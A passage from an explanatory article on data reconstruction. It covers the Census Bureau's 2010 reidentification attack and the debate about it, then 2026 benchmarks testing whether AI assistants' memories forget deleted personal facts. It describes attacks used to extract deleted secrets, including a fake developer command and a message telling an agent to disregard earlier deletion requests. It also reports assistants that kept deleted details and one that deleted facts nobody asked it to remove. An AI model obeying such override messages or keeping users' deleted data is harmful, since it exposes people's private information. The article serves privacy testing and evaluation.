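The attacker can tell from the published tables alone that there is only one such list. To check, the software looks for two solutions, $n$ and $n'$, that both fit every table and are as different as possible. In simplified form, for a block with $N$ residents, it computes

$$\max_{n,\,n'} \; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{s,a,r,h} \left| n_{s,a,r,h} - n'_{s,a,r,h} \right|,$$

the largest share of residents on whom two solutions can disagree. If the answer is zero, every solution is the same, and the attacker knows that the reconstructed list is an exact copy of the records behind the tables.

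The answer was zero for 70% of the 6.2 million inhabited blocks. These blocks had 97 million residents, which is only 31% of the population, because the blocks that the tables pin down tend to be small. In the remaining blocks, the tables still give the exact number of males and females in each age group, so only race and ethnicity are in doubt. Across the whole country, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records can be wrong about either. More tables would reduce the doubt further. An earlier run without two of the race tables had found a unique solution for 83 million people instead of 97 million. (Liu and colleagues found no block with a unique solution, but they were reconstructing households with ten attributes each, which leaves much more room for alternatives.)

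At this stage the attacker has a copy of the swapped file, which contains no names and puts some households in the wrong place. Swapping had changed little, though, as 96% of the records in the file still matched an actual response from the same block. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the share was 74%.

### Putting names to the records

To attach names to the reconstructed records, the attacker needs an outside file with people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The address gives the block and the birth date gives the age. For each person in the file, the software looks for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age. If there is none, it looks for one with the same block, sex and age group. It then adds the matching record's race and ethnicity to the person's entry, using each record only once. Abowd and colleagues checked the results against the real census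 responses.

The study used two outside files. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. It was out of date or wrong about many people, and only 37% of its usable records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group. The other simulated a very well-informed attacker who had the correct block, sex and age for 276 million people, taken from the census, but not their race or ethnicity.

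The well-informed attacker found a matching record for 267.8 million people and got the race and ethnicity of 208.5 million of them (77.9%) right. With the commercial data, the attack found 166.1 million matches and got 41.2% of them right.

Those totals are weak evidence about privacy, because most Americans live near people of the same race. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, proposed comparing the attack with guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each block. Abowd and colleagues ran that comparison and found that guessing, given the same matches, is right 76.6% of the time with the good outside file and 45.9% with the commercial one. For the population as a whole, then, guessing is about as accurate as the attack, and with the commercial data it is more accurate.

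Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, had already made a broader version of this criticism. The Bureau initially reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real resident of the block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated blocks of realistic sizes and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right in 77.8% of cases, and multiplying the two rates gives an expected match rate of 40.9% on all four characteristics. They concluded that the reconstruction did little better than a random number generator.

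Jarmin and colleagues reply that this simulation can count the same real person as a success many times. By its scoring, an attacker who guessed that everyone in the United States was a 50-year-old woman would be right about 57% of the time, although such women made up less than 1% of the population. So the 40.9% isn't a rate at which anyone identifies people. Ruggles and Van Riper were still right that the Bureau had announced a success rate with nothing to compare it to.

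### The people a guess gets wrong

The comparison also has to separate a leak from ordinary inference. Abowd and colleagues do this in the spirit of differential privacy, by asking what an attacker could infer without the target's own response. For example, 96.7% of the people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, were White in 2020, so anyone can guess that a resident is White without seeing that person's census form.

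Suppose nine of a block's ten residents are White and one is Asian. Anyone guessing that person's race from the other nine responses would say White, so an attacker who says Asian can only have got this from the person's own response.

Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at the 3.4 million people who differed from the most common race and ethnicity on their block, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived on a block with a unique solution. The well-informed attacker found a match for 2.4 million of them and got the race and ethnicity right for 2.3 million, or 95% of the matches. For the same matches, guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's mix was right 20% of the time.

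The paper's abstract combines these figures to report 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people, but the attack correctly identified only 68% of the 3.4 million. It found no match for about 0.9 million of them because the swapped file had nobody of their sex and age group on their block, so swapping did hide some people. With the commercial file, the vulnerable group shrank to 908,000. The attacker matched 587,000 of them, and 95% of those matches were again correct.

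In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected that an attacker can't trust any one reconstruction because a vast number of others fit the tables equally well. His example is a tract (a group of blocks) in Laramie County, Wyoming, where 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 lived on nine blocks. The tract tables give their exact ages: one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29. The block tables don't show who lived where, so there are 13 × 792 × 10 × 3 = 308,880 ways to assign the ages. He built ten reconstructions for all 338 men of that age group in the tract and linked each to an outside file. On average, two reconstructions gave a record the same identity only 16% of the time.

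The solutions in Muralidhar's example differ only in exact age, though, and the attack doesn't depend on exact age. If one of the 13 was the only man aged 25 to 29 on his block, the man in that age group is Black in all 308,880 solutions. Jarmin and colleagues add that Muralidhar used seven race categories, while the block tables have 63, and that the block he chose had 450 residents, while the average was about 50. His objection holds for large blocks with many similar residents, but the 97 million figure excludes those blocks.

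Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer argued in a 2023 article that reconstruction doesn't imply reidentification, because a correctly protected set of tables would also have suppressed risky figures. According to Jarmin and colleagues, the 2010 tables used in the attack had no suppression. Simson Garfinkel, a co-author of the attack, replied in the same issue with a title stating that the older techniques "were not an option" for 2020.

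*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy by critics of the 2020 system, makes a criticism that is harder to answer, which is that nobody outside the Bureau has ever been documented revealing an identified person's answers from census data. Jarmin and colleagues respond that an attacker who profits from a breach has no reason to report it, and that the Bureau doesn't publicly confirm specific breaches. They quote a state demographer who told colleagues that people could already rebuild records from earlier census tables, but that it was "just a pain in the neck". Still, the attack recovered only race and ethnicity, which for many people are no secret. Abowd and colleagues suggest that similar methods could expose same-sex marriages, adopted children or overcrowded flats, but they didn't test this.

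### The alternatives under the same attack

For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to a system based on differential privacy. The system adds random noise to the counts, working down from the nation through states, counties and tracts to blocks, and then generates a file of artificial individuals from the noisy counts. All the tables come from that file, so the tables and the individual records have the same protection. The Bureau also published the source code.

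Abowd and colleagues ran the new system and two stronger versions of swapping on the 2010 responses, then attacked each output. The table shows how the well-informed attacker fared against the same 3.4 million vulnerable people.

| Protection | Matches found (millions) | Race and ethnicity right (millions) | Share of matches right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 tables | 2.42 | 2.30 | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 3.19 | 3.11 | 97% |
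| Swapping 50% of households | 2.01 | 1.57 | 78% |
| 2020 system | 0.67 | 0.15 | 22% |
| Guessing from the block's mix, for comparison | 2.42 | 0.49 | 20% |

The 5% experiment protected people less well than the real 2010 swapping because it didn't concentrate on small blocks. Even with half of all households swapped, the attacker was still right about three times out of four. Most of the statistics produced that way were also far less accurate than those from the 2020 system. Against the 2020 system, the attacker was hardly more reliable than someone guessing from the block's mix of residents.

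They also tried suppression, using the rules of the 1980 census. Even before complementary suppression, these rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states need to redraw voting districts. Districts must have roughly equal populations, so states cannot draw them from blocks whose counts are missing.

In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 8% of the 2020 system's records matched a real response on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, compared with 74% for the 2010 file. The noise that protects these residents also makes the figures for any one small block nearly useless. Christopher Kenny and colleagues argued in 2021 that the 2020 system distorted redistricting data and undercounted minorities. They also predicted the race and ethnicity of North Carolina voters with about 90% accuracy from surnames and census data, and treated inference this accurate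 as equivalent to disclosure.

Jarmin and colleagues answer the second argument with the same test. The voter records date from 2021, and the predictions also worked for many voters who had lived elsewhere in 2010, so the information must have come from other people's responses. On accuracy, they object that Kenny's team measured percentage changes and therefore left out every count that stayed at zero. In one test release, 13.6 billion of 15.1 billion figures stayed at zero. They estimate that the reported errors for small populations are about ten times too large.

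Counting the zeros is fair when judging the accuracy of the whole release, but it doesn't help a planner who needs one of the other 1.5 billion figures. Jarmin and colleagues say that for counties, ordinary census errors, such as failing to count people, matter much more than the noise. The 2020 census had a net undercount of about 5% for the Hispanic population. They concede that for single blocks, the two kinds of error are of similar size.

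### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, decided the argument by order. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as DAO 216-26, covers all official statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. It forbids noise infusion and makes coarsening the preferred method. It allows suppression only as a last resort, when coarsening is illegal or would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

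The order gives little reasoning. It makes accurate and objective information a primary objective, commits the department to balancing accuracy with confidentiality, and declares any use of noise inconsistent with the department's policies. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* adds that noise had raised concerns that it made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau counts household swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the ban covers the methods used in both 2010 and 2020. It doesn't affect statistics already published.

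In *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other leading researchers, Cynthia Dwork (2026), one of the inventors of differential privacy, calls the permitted methods techniques of the early 1970s and blames the order on "political interest, not scientific merit". She cites an explainer from the Center for Renewing America, founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director. In it, the center complains that under differential privacy nobody could determine individuals' citizenship from the census, even if the census asked about it. Dwork points out that the Census Act forbids publishing data that would make this possible.

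Their technical objection uses the example of a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing the number of brewery workers in North Bend would reveal one firm's size, so the agency instead publishes the number of beer workers in each town and the numbers of brewery and bottling workers in the whole county. Each figure then covers two firms. But the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned, and if their headcounts are public, anyone can subtract them from the published totals to get the headcounts of the other two firms.

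In the earlier table of towns and trades, anyone who knows one hidden figure can work out the other three. Every published figure followed the coarsening rule, but the two private firms' sizes were still exposed. An agency could prevent this by coarsening further, to a single figure for the whole county, but that figure would be of little use to a prospective brewer.

Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that the order's supporters find coarsening and suppression more transparent and easier to understand. A reader can see that a figure is missing or rounded, whereas most readers of the 2010 tables did not know that the Bureau had swapped households. But rounding also makes figures less accurate. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), by APDU, an association of public data users, argues that newer methods often give more accurate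 results than rounding at the same level of privacy. The association also says that some critics of the 2020 system have deep concerns about the order.

*Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) reports a Census Bureau simulation in which only 10% of the data in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a set of local employment figures, could still be published without noise.

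The first visible consequence was a delay to the American Community Survey, which supplies most local figures on subjects such as income, housing and commuting each year. The one-year estimates for 2024 came out on 11 September 2025, according to ProximityOne's *2024 American Community Survey*. On 4 August 2026 the Census Bureau said it had no date yet for the next set because it was assessing the order's impact. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote in September that the order had directly caused the delay. The Census Bureau published the new estimates on 29 October, seven weeks later in the year than the previous set.

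On 4 December 2026 the Census Bureau said it was working towards releasing the five-year estimates, which cover smaller places, in January 2027. It had scheduled the previous set for 29 January 2026, so the new date alone doesn't suggest a further delay. The Bureau plans to make the survey comply fully with the order by 2029 and to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Until then, nobody outside the government can test how well coarsening protects a full census.

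### Testing by attack

The Bureau learned that its 2010 tables were unsafe by trying to reconstruct the individual records behind them. The tables had satisfied the rules of the time, which treated tables and individual records as separate risks and did not require anyone to solve all the tables together. Abowd and colleagues compare the exercise to penetration tests, in which companies hire people to break into their computers, and recommend repeating it as attackers' software improves. The Bureau held back the details until the 2020 census was over. It has since released programs that anyone can use to rebuild all 308,745,538 records from public tables.

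Outsiders can confirm that a block has only one solution, but as Muralidhar complained, they can't check whether the attached names and races are right. That takes the confidential responses, which the Bureau had kept and could use for the check.

To test its assistant in the same way, a company would need to know Maya's diagnosis to check whether an attack on her remaining memories had recovered it, but the company is supposed to have deleted that diagnosis. It could run the attack just before deleting the original, or use invented people whose secrets the testers chose. It would also need to measure how often the same attacker would guess epilepsy about a user who had never mentioned it, a comparison that the Bureau's first results lacked.

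## How often does a deleted fact survive in copies and summaries?

In 2026, several teams tested deletion on invented users whose secrets they knew. In most of these tests, questioning the software still revealed the deleted fact, usually because the software had generated other text from the deleted message.

The survey by Ding and colleagues gives a reason to expect deleted facts to survive in copies and summaries. Only 66 of the 435 works it covers deal with forgetting, and those usually lower old memories in the search ranking without removing them. Where a user can delete an entry, the deletion removes the entry shown on the screen but not the summaries and embeddings made from it.

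### Two agents, one secret

In AfterDeleteBench, Saleh and colleagues gave each of their invented people a secret code and ran two copies of the same agent for each person. One copy received a message containing the code. The other received a neutral message in its place and was otherwise identical. In both cases the software built up the memory, deleted that one message, and asked "What is my…?" about the code. An answer counted only if it matched the code character for character. The result is the difference between the two shares of people whose code came back:

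$$\Delta\text{Rec} = \text{Rec}_{\text{told}} - \text{Rec}_{\text{never told}}.$$

The team compared two kinds of memory. Flat memory holds only the original records. Summarised memory also holds a summary, which the software writes before the deletion and does not update afterwards. The software makes this crude summary by sorting the records and joining their texts end to end, so the summary contains a word-for-word copy of the deleted message.

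With summarised memory, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the deleted code to a single direct question for 68% of 200 people. For a further 200 people, whose names and code types the researchers had held back until the final test, the figure was 64%. The agents that had never received the code produced it for none of the 200 people in either group, so guessing doesn't explain the recoveries. With flat memory, nothing came back. (Questions can't detect text that only someone with the files could read, such as the embeddings that Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered from a database's disk.)

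It is odd that the rate wasn't closer to 100%, since the summary contained the whole message and the model read the entire memory. Most of the shortfall comes from codes whose parts were in separate records. In the first group, the agent revealed none of those 50 codes, but it revealed 48 of the 50 stated in a single record, 38 of the 50 repeated in several records, and all 50 that came with related clues. Without the split codes, the rate is 91%, so "two thirds" largely reflects the mix of secrets that the researchers chose. They also didn't test an agent that received the code and kept it, which would have shown how often this model answers correctly when nothing is missing.

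Clever questioning added little. The best of eight questioning strategies, which could ask up to ten questions, recovered about 74% of the codes. Across all runs, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question.

### Secrets in pieces

Saleh and colleagues tested whether the zero for codes in separate records means that splitting a secret protects it. They used new people whose codes each consisted of a region, a word and a number. After the deletion, the memory held the three labelled parts in separate places, but the complete code appeared nowhere. The rule for joining the parts was public.

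One question then recovered the complete code in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the test group. The models were Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3, with 104 people in each group. In one group Qwen did better with the parts (82%) than with a memory that held the complete code (54%), so these rates reflect the habits of small models as well as the information left behind. A stronger model might join the parts more reliably, or it might refuse more often. (Secrets that no record states even in part, which Zhang and colleagues studied, are a separate problem.)

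When the memory lacked the number, no model produced a complete code. The models still repeated the region in 69 to 104 of the 104 cases, but a test for the complete code scores those cases as zero. The equivalent for Maya would be a summary that omits the word "epilepsy" but still says she was diagnosed with a neurological condition in March.

Saleh and colleagues then ran their procedure for rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted message. After that, no question recovered any code, whether the memory had stored it whole or in parts.

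Two features of the test made this easy. The software had a complete list of what went into every summary, which real agents may or may not be able to keep. Rebuilding a summary also only meant joining texts again, which can't go wrong. In a real assistant, a language model would rewrite the summary, and *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that small models are bad at this. In its example, the assistant applies the user's own rule to the calendar to list important contacts, and the list has to change when a meeting disappears or the rule changes. Each of four small open models got at most 25% of such changed values right, while a program that recomputed them exactly got at least 91%. A stronger model that could see all the relevant records came close to the program.

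Saleh and colleagues also tried a simpler safeguard. When a user deletes a secret, the system keeps a keyed fingerprint of it and refuses to save any new memory that matches exactly. This is useful because an agent that reveals a deleted fact may then save its own reply. The filter stopped every such save, but agents in the first group still gave the code in a fresh session in 68% of cases because the old summary remained.

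### A zero that came from the scoring

Saleh and colleagues nearly concluded that deletion had worked perfectly for Mistral and Phi-3, because a mismatch between their prompt and their scoring program gave both models zero recoveries. They had prompted the models to put the answer inside a nested field, but the program checked one level up. Qwen often put its answer there anyway, while Mistral and Phi-3 mostly didn't.

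The team had not saved the replies from those runs, so it ran a new test and saved the replies. In the first group, 148 of Mistral's 200 replies and 150 of Phi-3's contained the deleted code, but the program scored them all as failures to recover it. Once the prompt asked for the answer in the right place, the official counts rose to 141 and 150. The control had not revealed the error, because the never-told agents again produced no codes, but anyone who read a few replies would have seen it.

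### What a summary keeps

Real summaries leave things out, and Chen and colleagues measured how this affects deletion. They hid random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in conversations from LongMemEval, a collection of long chat histories with questions about them. Before deleting anything, they tested how easily someone chatting with the agent could get the codes out.

When the agent stored the user's messages as written, Google's Gemma 3 12B model revealed 73% of the codes on average. When the agent stored only key personal facts, the rate fell to 29% because the summariser had not copied most of the codes. The share of ordinary questions about the user that the model answered correctly fell only from 57% to 52%.

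Fetching more memories per search also increased extraction, but mainly for unsummarised messages. Fetching six instead of one raised the share of codes extracted from 47% to 90%, and the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 46% to 66%. With key facts, fetching more made almost no difference in these histories, but it raised extraction from 20% to 34% in the longer LoCoMo conversations.

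For deletion, Chen and colleagues defined a Forgetting Residue Score. They delete a code, repeat the same attacks, and record the share of codes that still come out of each tier $t$ of the memory, either the original messages or the summaries. The score is the worse of the two:

$$\text{FRS}_{\text{worst}} = \max\big(\text{FRS}_{\text{messages}},\ \text{FRS}_{\text{summaries}}\big).$$

The table gives the scores for Gemma, from 50 conversations.

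| What the system deletes | Memory of original messages | Memory with key-fact summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% |
| The code in the original message | 0% | 21% |
| The same, then rewrites the summaries | 0% | 0% |
| The code in every tier | 0% | 0% |
| The code in every tier, with a marker left in its place | 0% | 0% |

About 20% of codes survived in summaries after the original message was deleted, compared with 21% when nothing was deleted. Deleting the original therefore made no difference to the summaries. The other codes were missing because the summariser had never written them down, not because deletion removed them. Any fact that does reach a summary stays there after the original message is deleted.

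A diagnosis is much more likely to reach a summary than a random code. When the same study tested agents' memory of ordinary facts, recall of facts that can be paraphrased stayed at about 44% however hard the system compressed the memory, while recall of exact strings fell from 40% to 32%. So the residue for a fact like Maya's epilepsy is probably well above 20%. Chen and colleagues couldn't measure it because their test looks for the exact code and would miss a paraphrase.

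The results of some attacks also depended on the model. Gemma revealed codes in response to a fake developer command, but OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini never did.

The abstract Chen and colleagues posted on the ICML conference site differs slightly from their paper. The abstract reports that summarising cut extraction by 76% for Gemma and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, while the paper reports about 60% for both. In the abstract, only removing or redacting the code everywhere brought the residue to zero, while the paper adds rewriting the summaries. Both report that deleting the original alone is not enough.

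### Finding the right entries

Chen and colleagues' deletion procedure was given the exact string to look for. A real system has to work out which entries a request refers to, and Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, tested that step with a benchmark called ForgetEval. Each case stores some facts, sends a command to replace or delete one of them, and then runs a search. The system passes if the top ten results contain everything they should and nothing they shouldn't. The test therefore checks what the model would be given to read before it answers.

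Two plain stores, Yang's own system Lethe and the built-in store of LangGraph (a toolkit for building agents), each passed more than 99% of 1,000 simple cases, and mem0 passed 89%. MemPalace, which keeps everything by design, passed none. Yang then wrote or collected 385 harder cases, and the first three systems passed only 63% to 68% of them.

Yang compared thirteen configurations, which differ mainly in how they match a request to stored entries. The table shows results for four of them on the kinds of case where the results differ most.

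| Kind of case | Lethe: matches words | Letta: matches embeddings | A-MEM: a model tags each memory when storing it | Lethe with a model that chooses what to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same identifier, written differently | 5% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| The same name in another script | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two nearly identical identifiers | 82% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Two facts in one sentence, one of them out of date | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

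A search for matching words misses anything worded differently, such as "seizure disorder" when the search is for "epilepsy". Matching embeddings finds those variants but also deletes similar entries that should stay, such as alice.smith@x when the target is alice@x. Yang credits A-MEM's perfect scores in the first two rows to its use of a language model when it stores a memory. But Letta scored the same with no language model involved, so similarity matching alone may explain the scores.

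The best results came from asking a language model, at the moment of deletion, which entries the request covers and what should remain. This raised Lethe from 63% to 92% overall and LangGraph's store from 63% to 93%, for about 17 cents per 385 cases. The method needs a capable model. Those gains came with DeepSeek-V3, while Qwen-2.5-72B's were less than half as large and Llama-3.1-70B returned answers that the software couldn't read. Letting a model manage memory while storing new facts can make results worse. With that feature on, mem0 fell from 68% to 44%, because it tended to link a new fact to the old one and keep both.

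DeepSeek-V3 also drafted 253 of the 385 cases, which might have favoured it, but the gain was even larger on the 132 cases that people wrote. It shrank to 12 and 18 points on 77 cases from four outside contributors, who had seen only descriptions of the categories.

ForgetEval's scoring has the opposite fault to AfterDeleteBench's. It searches the results for forbidden text, so when a system correctly deletes case number 12345 and keeps 123456, the search finds 12345 inside 123456 and records a failure. Yang audited 50 of Lethe's failures and found that 30% were errors of this general kind. The method is also unreliable for systems that reword what they store. Graphiti, which turns text into a network of linked facts, passed 7% of the cases it could attempt, but that is little evidence of whether it forgets. A system that kept a paraphrase of the forbidden fact could also pass.

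### Asking in ordinary words

ForgetEval sends every system a deletion command, but Maya asks for deletion in an ordinary message. Xie and colleagues tested whether agents act on such messages. Their benchmark, Bemula, has 50 invented users with up to 3,500 turns of conversation each, and 135 requests to forget something. The memory software had to recognise each request and act on it, because the researchers never called any system's delete function.

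Bemula also compares two versions of each agent, but its comparison agent is told the secret and then gets small talk instead of a request to forget it. This identifies systems that seem to forget only because they never stored the fact. AfterDeleteBench's comparison agent is never told the secret, which reveals lucky guesses. A full test would need both comparison agents, but each benchmark has only one.

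Six memory systems, and one setup that reread the whole transcript instead, ran on up to three language models. No combination passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. The table shows why for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. "Forgot" is the share of direct questions for which the agent correctly said the fact was unavailable or, if the user had replaced it, gave the new value. "Kept" is the share of questions about unrelated facts that it still answered correctly.

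| System | What a request can do to the stored text | Forgot | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | Nothing; the model can only obey the instruction | 26.8% | 73.3% |
| LangMem | Delete those notes that its search fetches | 37.9% | 20.0% |
| A-MEM | Overwrite related notes | 33.0% | 59.3% |
| LightMem | Nothing until a later offline update | 17.9% | 88.0% |
| SimpleMem | Nothing; it writes each note once | 16.1% | 82.7% |
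| Plain search over messages | Nothing; it stores the request as one more message | 14.7% | 67.3% |
| mem0 | Delete facts, if its own update step decides to | 8.5% | 80.0% |

The systems that could change stored text in response to a message did best at forgetting, except mem0, which rarely made such changes. Only LangMem had a deletion function that worked reliably enough during the conversation to matter, and the researchers had to switch it on. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem also deleted things that nobody had mentioned, such as a user's street address. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it forgot a similar amount (40.6%) but kept far more (74.0%), so the language model running it accounted for much of the difference.

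An agent that reread the whole transcript seemed to forget fairly well, but it was only following the instruction to forget. The most effective attack on it was a message telling it to disregard earlier deletion requests. Such a message wasn't needed against systems that left the fact in storage, where indirect questions or yes-or-no guesses usually worked better.

When a user replaced a fact, every system on the two stronger models gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but the old value usually stayed in memory. No system scored above 30.5% for protecting the old value against the attacks.

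The 1.5% figure reflects a strict standard. To pass one request, a system has to get about a dozen questions about it right, including all the attacks, plus three about unrelated facts. The attack scores can also understate how well a system resists attacks, because it earns credit only if the same attack works on the comparison agent. LangMem running on the Qwen3 model, for example, scored 9.4% against attacks, but it can't have leaked facts in all of the other 90.6% of cases, because it remembered only 21.9% of the facts to begin with. The scores for direct questions are a better guide, and they are still poor. A person who checked 100 of the automatic gradings agreed with 98.

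### Commercial assistants

Most of these tests used research software and invented secrets, and many used small models. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested deletion in five assistants that people use. In June and July 2026 they opened free accounts and had ordinary-looking conversations as two invented people, each with 83 personal details. They then deleted the chat history and saved memories through the products' own controls, waited 48 hours, and asked about each detail in several ways.

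All five assistants still gave some of the details. Averaged over conversations and ways of asking, the rates were 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for the companion app Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Google's Gemini and 2.1% for Claude. ChatGPT's answers mentioned a bowel disease and an estrangement from parents.

These figures are much less certain than those from AfterDeleteBench, because Jarin and colleagues report no results from an account that had never received the details, for comparison. They chose unusual values to make correct guesses unlikely, but some details, such as whether someone drinks or lives with a partner, have few possible answers. Copilot's results are also hard to explain. It answered 23.8% of direct questions correctly after ordinary conversations, but only 1.9% after conversations containing phrases like "remember this", even though those phrases had made it store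 more.

The same study found that after ordinary conversations, ChatGPT's list of saved memories showed about 40% of the details. When the researchers deleted the chat history and also asked ChatGPT about each detail, they found that it had kept about 81%. If Maya didn't find her epilepsy in the list, she couldn't conclude that the assistant had forgotten it, and she would have no entry to delete.

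## Can a deleted fact be worked out from memories that never state it?

Suppose Maya's provider deletes everything derived from her 3 March message. The clinic appointment, the lamotrigine reminder and the message about driving remain.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much they reveal. Assume that 2% of people like Maya have epilepsy, and that each clue is five times likelier to turn up for someone who has it than for someone who doesn't. The odds of epilepsy are the chance $p$ that she has it divided by the chance that she doesn't, and each clue multiplies the odds by five. After $k$ clues,

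$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 5^k.$$

| Clues the reader has | Chance that Maya has epilepsy |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One | 9% |
| Two | 34% |
| All three | 72% |

These numbers are invented. Taking lamotrigine probably raises the odds of epilepsy by much more than a factor of five. If it were fifty times as likely among people with epilepsy as among people without it, it would raise the probability from 2% to about 50% by itself. The formula also assumes that the clues are independent within each group, meaning that one clue doesn't make another likelier. But people with other neurological conditions also see neurologists and give up driving, so the second of those clues adds less than the first.

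Deleting the 3 March message changes nothing in the table. To keep a reader's estimate below 10%, the provider would also have to delete two of the three clues, which would remove an appointment or a reminder that Maya still needs.

### Secrets with known clues

Zhang and colleagues built the MemCut benchmark to measure how often clues like these survive a deletion. It contains 456 secrets hidden in fifteen invented conversations, each covering one to three months of work, family and social life in about 2,900 messages. The researchers designed every secret and its clues by hand, used a language model only to write out the dialogue, and spent at least twelve hours on each conversation.

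Each secret has at least one message that states it outright, called the disclosure, and about eight others that support it without stating it. The supporting messages are ordinary business, such as a booking or a filing, and nearly all of them come from different sessions than the disclosure. A model given only the most helpful supporting message for each secret recovered none of the secrets, but it recovered 96% to 99% when given all of the supporting messages.

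In one example, the user wants the assistant to forget that Arden Advisory, a firm their company hired, belongs to the wife of the company's chief financial officer. Working out this fact requires four links, each supported by two records.

| Link | Records that support it |
|---|---|
| The company hired Arden | The contract; a note that Ravi, the CFO, hired Arden |
| Nina Shah owns Arden | Arden's company filing; a letter Nina signed as its owner |
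| Nina is Ravi's wife | A dinner hosted by the couple; a table booked for their anniversary |
| Ravi Shah is the CFO | The note that Ravi, the CFO, hired Arden; a staff list |

To work out the secret, a reader needs records that cover every link. A minimal sufficient set is a group of records that is enough to do this, but would not be if any record were removed. There are eight such sets here. Four use the note about Ravi, which covers two links, and four use the contract and the staff list instead.

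To forget the secret, the assistant has to spoil all eight. If $D$ is the disclosure, $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of minimal sufficient sets and $X$ the set of deleted messages, the condition is

$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}.$$

Zhang and colleagues define a cut as a group of clues that includes at least one from every sufficient set. The two records behind any one link form a cut, so deleting both is enough to keep the secret from being worked out. Deleting more records can still fail if they don't include a cut. The note, the letter and the anniversary booking still prove the whole secret if the assistant deletes only the other four records, which are the contract, the filing, the dinner and the staff list.

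The average secret can be inferred from any of about sixteen minimal sets of messages. In theory, preventing all of these inferences requires deleting only a few messages, three on average and never more than five.

### What survived the clean-up

The researchers tried three ways of deleting a secret. The simplest removes the disclosure and everything derived from it. The second also runs the user's request through the assistant's own memory search and deletes the ten best matches. The third has a language model read the twenty best matches and choose the ten to delete. They ran all three on five memory designs, each with four language models (DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and MiMo).

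Afterwards, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about the secret in two ways. For native recovery, the model saw whatever the assistant's own search fetched for that question. For residual recovery, it instead saw every surviving memory that came from the secret's clues or its disclosure. The model could decline to answer, and it had to choose correctly with the options in both orders.

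Residual recovery overstates what a real attacker could do, because a real attacker would have to find the clues and would not have four answers to choose from. Finding the clues is the smaller obstacle. An average conversation is about 116,000 tokens long, which many current models can read at once, so someone who has the files can give a model everything.

Each range in the table covers the four language models.

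| Memory design | Recoverable after deleting the disclosure | After ten more deletions, by search rank | After ten more deletions, chosen by a model | Of the last, revealed by the assistant's own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over single messages | 96–99% | 59–62% | 41–46% | 8–11% |
| Search over whole sessions | 97–99% | 71–74% | 54–64% | 4–11% |
| MemoryBank | 93–99% | 81–86% | 72–76% | 13–17% |
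| Nemori | 85–94% | 65–69% | 52–57% | 25–33% |
| LightMem | 89–94% | 48–58% | 39–43% | 20–23% |

Deleting only the disclosure left 85% to 99% of the secrets recoverable. Ten further deletions, twice as many as any secret required, still left 39% to 76% recoverable, even when a model chose them. The two plain search designs write no summaries, so the secrets in those designs were recoverable from the clues themselves, not from the leftover copies described in the previous section.

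The last column is what a user would notice. In one row of the full results, for search over single messages with DeepSeek, residual recovery after the model-guided clean-up was 44.3% and native recovery 10.3%. That is 202 secrets and 47 secrets out of 456. The researchers define a hidden-risk share as the part of residual recovery that the assistant's own search misses:

$$\frac{44.3 - 10.3}{44.3} = 76.7\%.$$

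Testing this assistant by chatting with it would miss more than three quarters of the secrets that could still be worked out from its memory after the strongest clean-up. The share missed was 5% before any deletion and 39% after the disclosure was deleted. It rose with each stronger clean-up because the clean-up and the later questions use the same search, so clues that are hard to find stay in memory but out of the answers. The measured share is slightly too low, because the subtraction also counts the occasional secret that the assistant's search found and the direct test missed.

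### Why the clean-up missed the clues

The four kinds of secrets differ in how their clues fit together. The percentages were measured after the model-guided clean-up and averaged over all the designs except search over whole sessions.

| Kind | Example | Smallest cut, on average | Still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact assembly | A code name, a site visit and an address identify a takeover target | 3.2 messages | 60% |
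| Relation chain | The CFO's wife owns the firm | 2.7 messages | 72% |
| Aggregation | Several payments add up to a debt | 3.1 messages | 24% |
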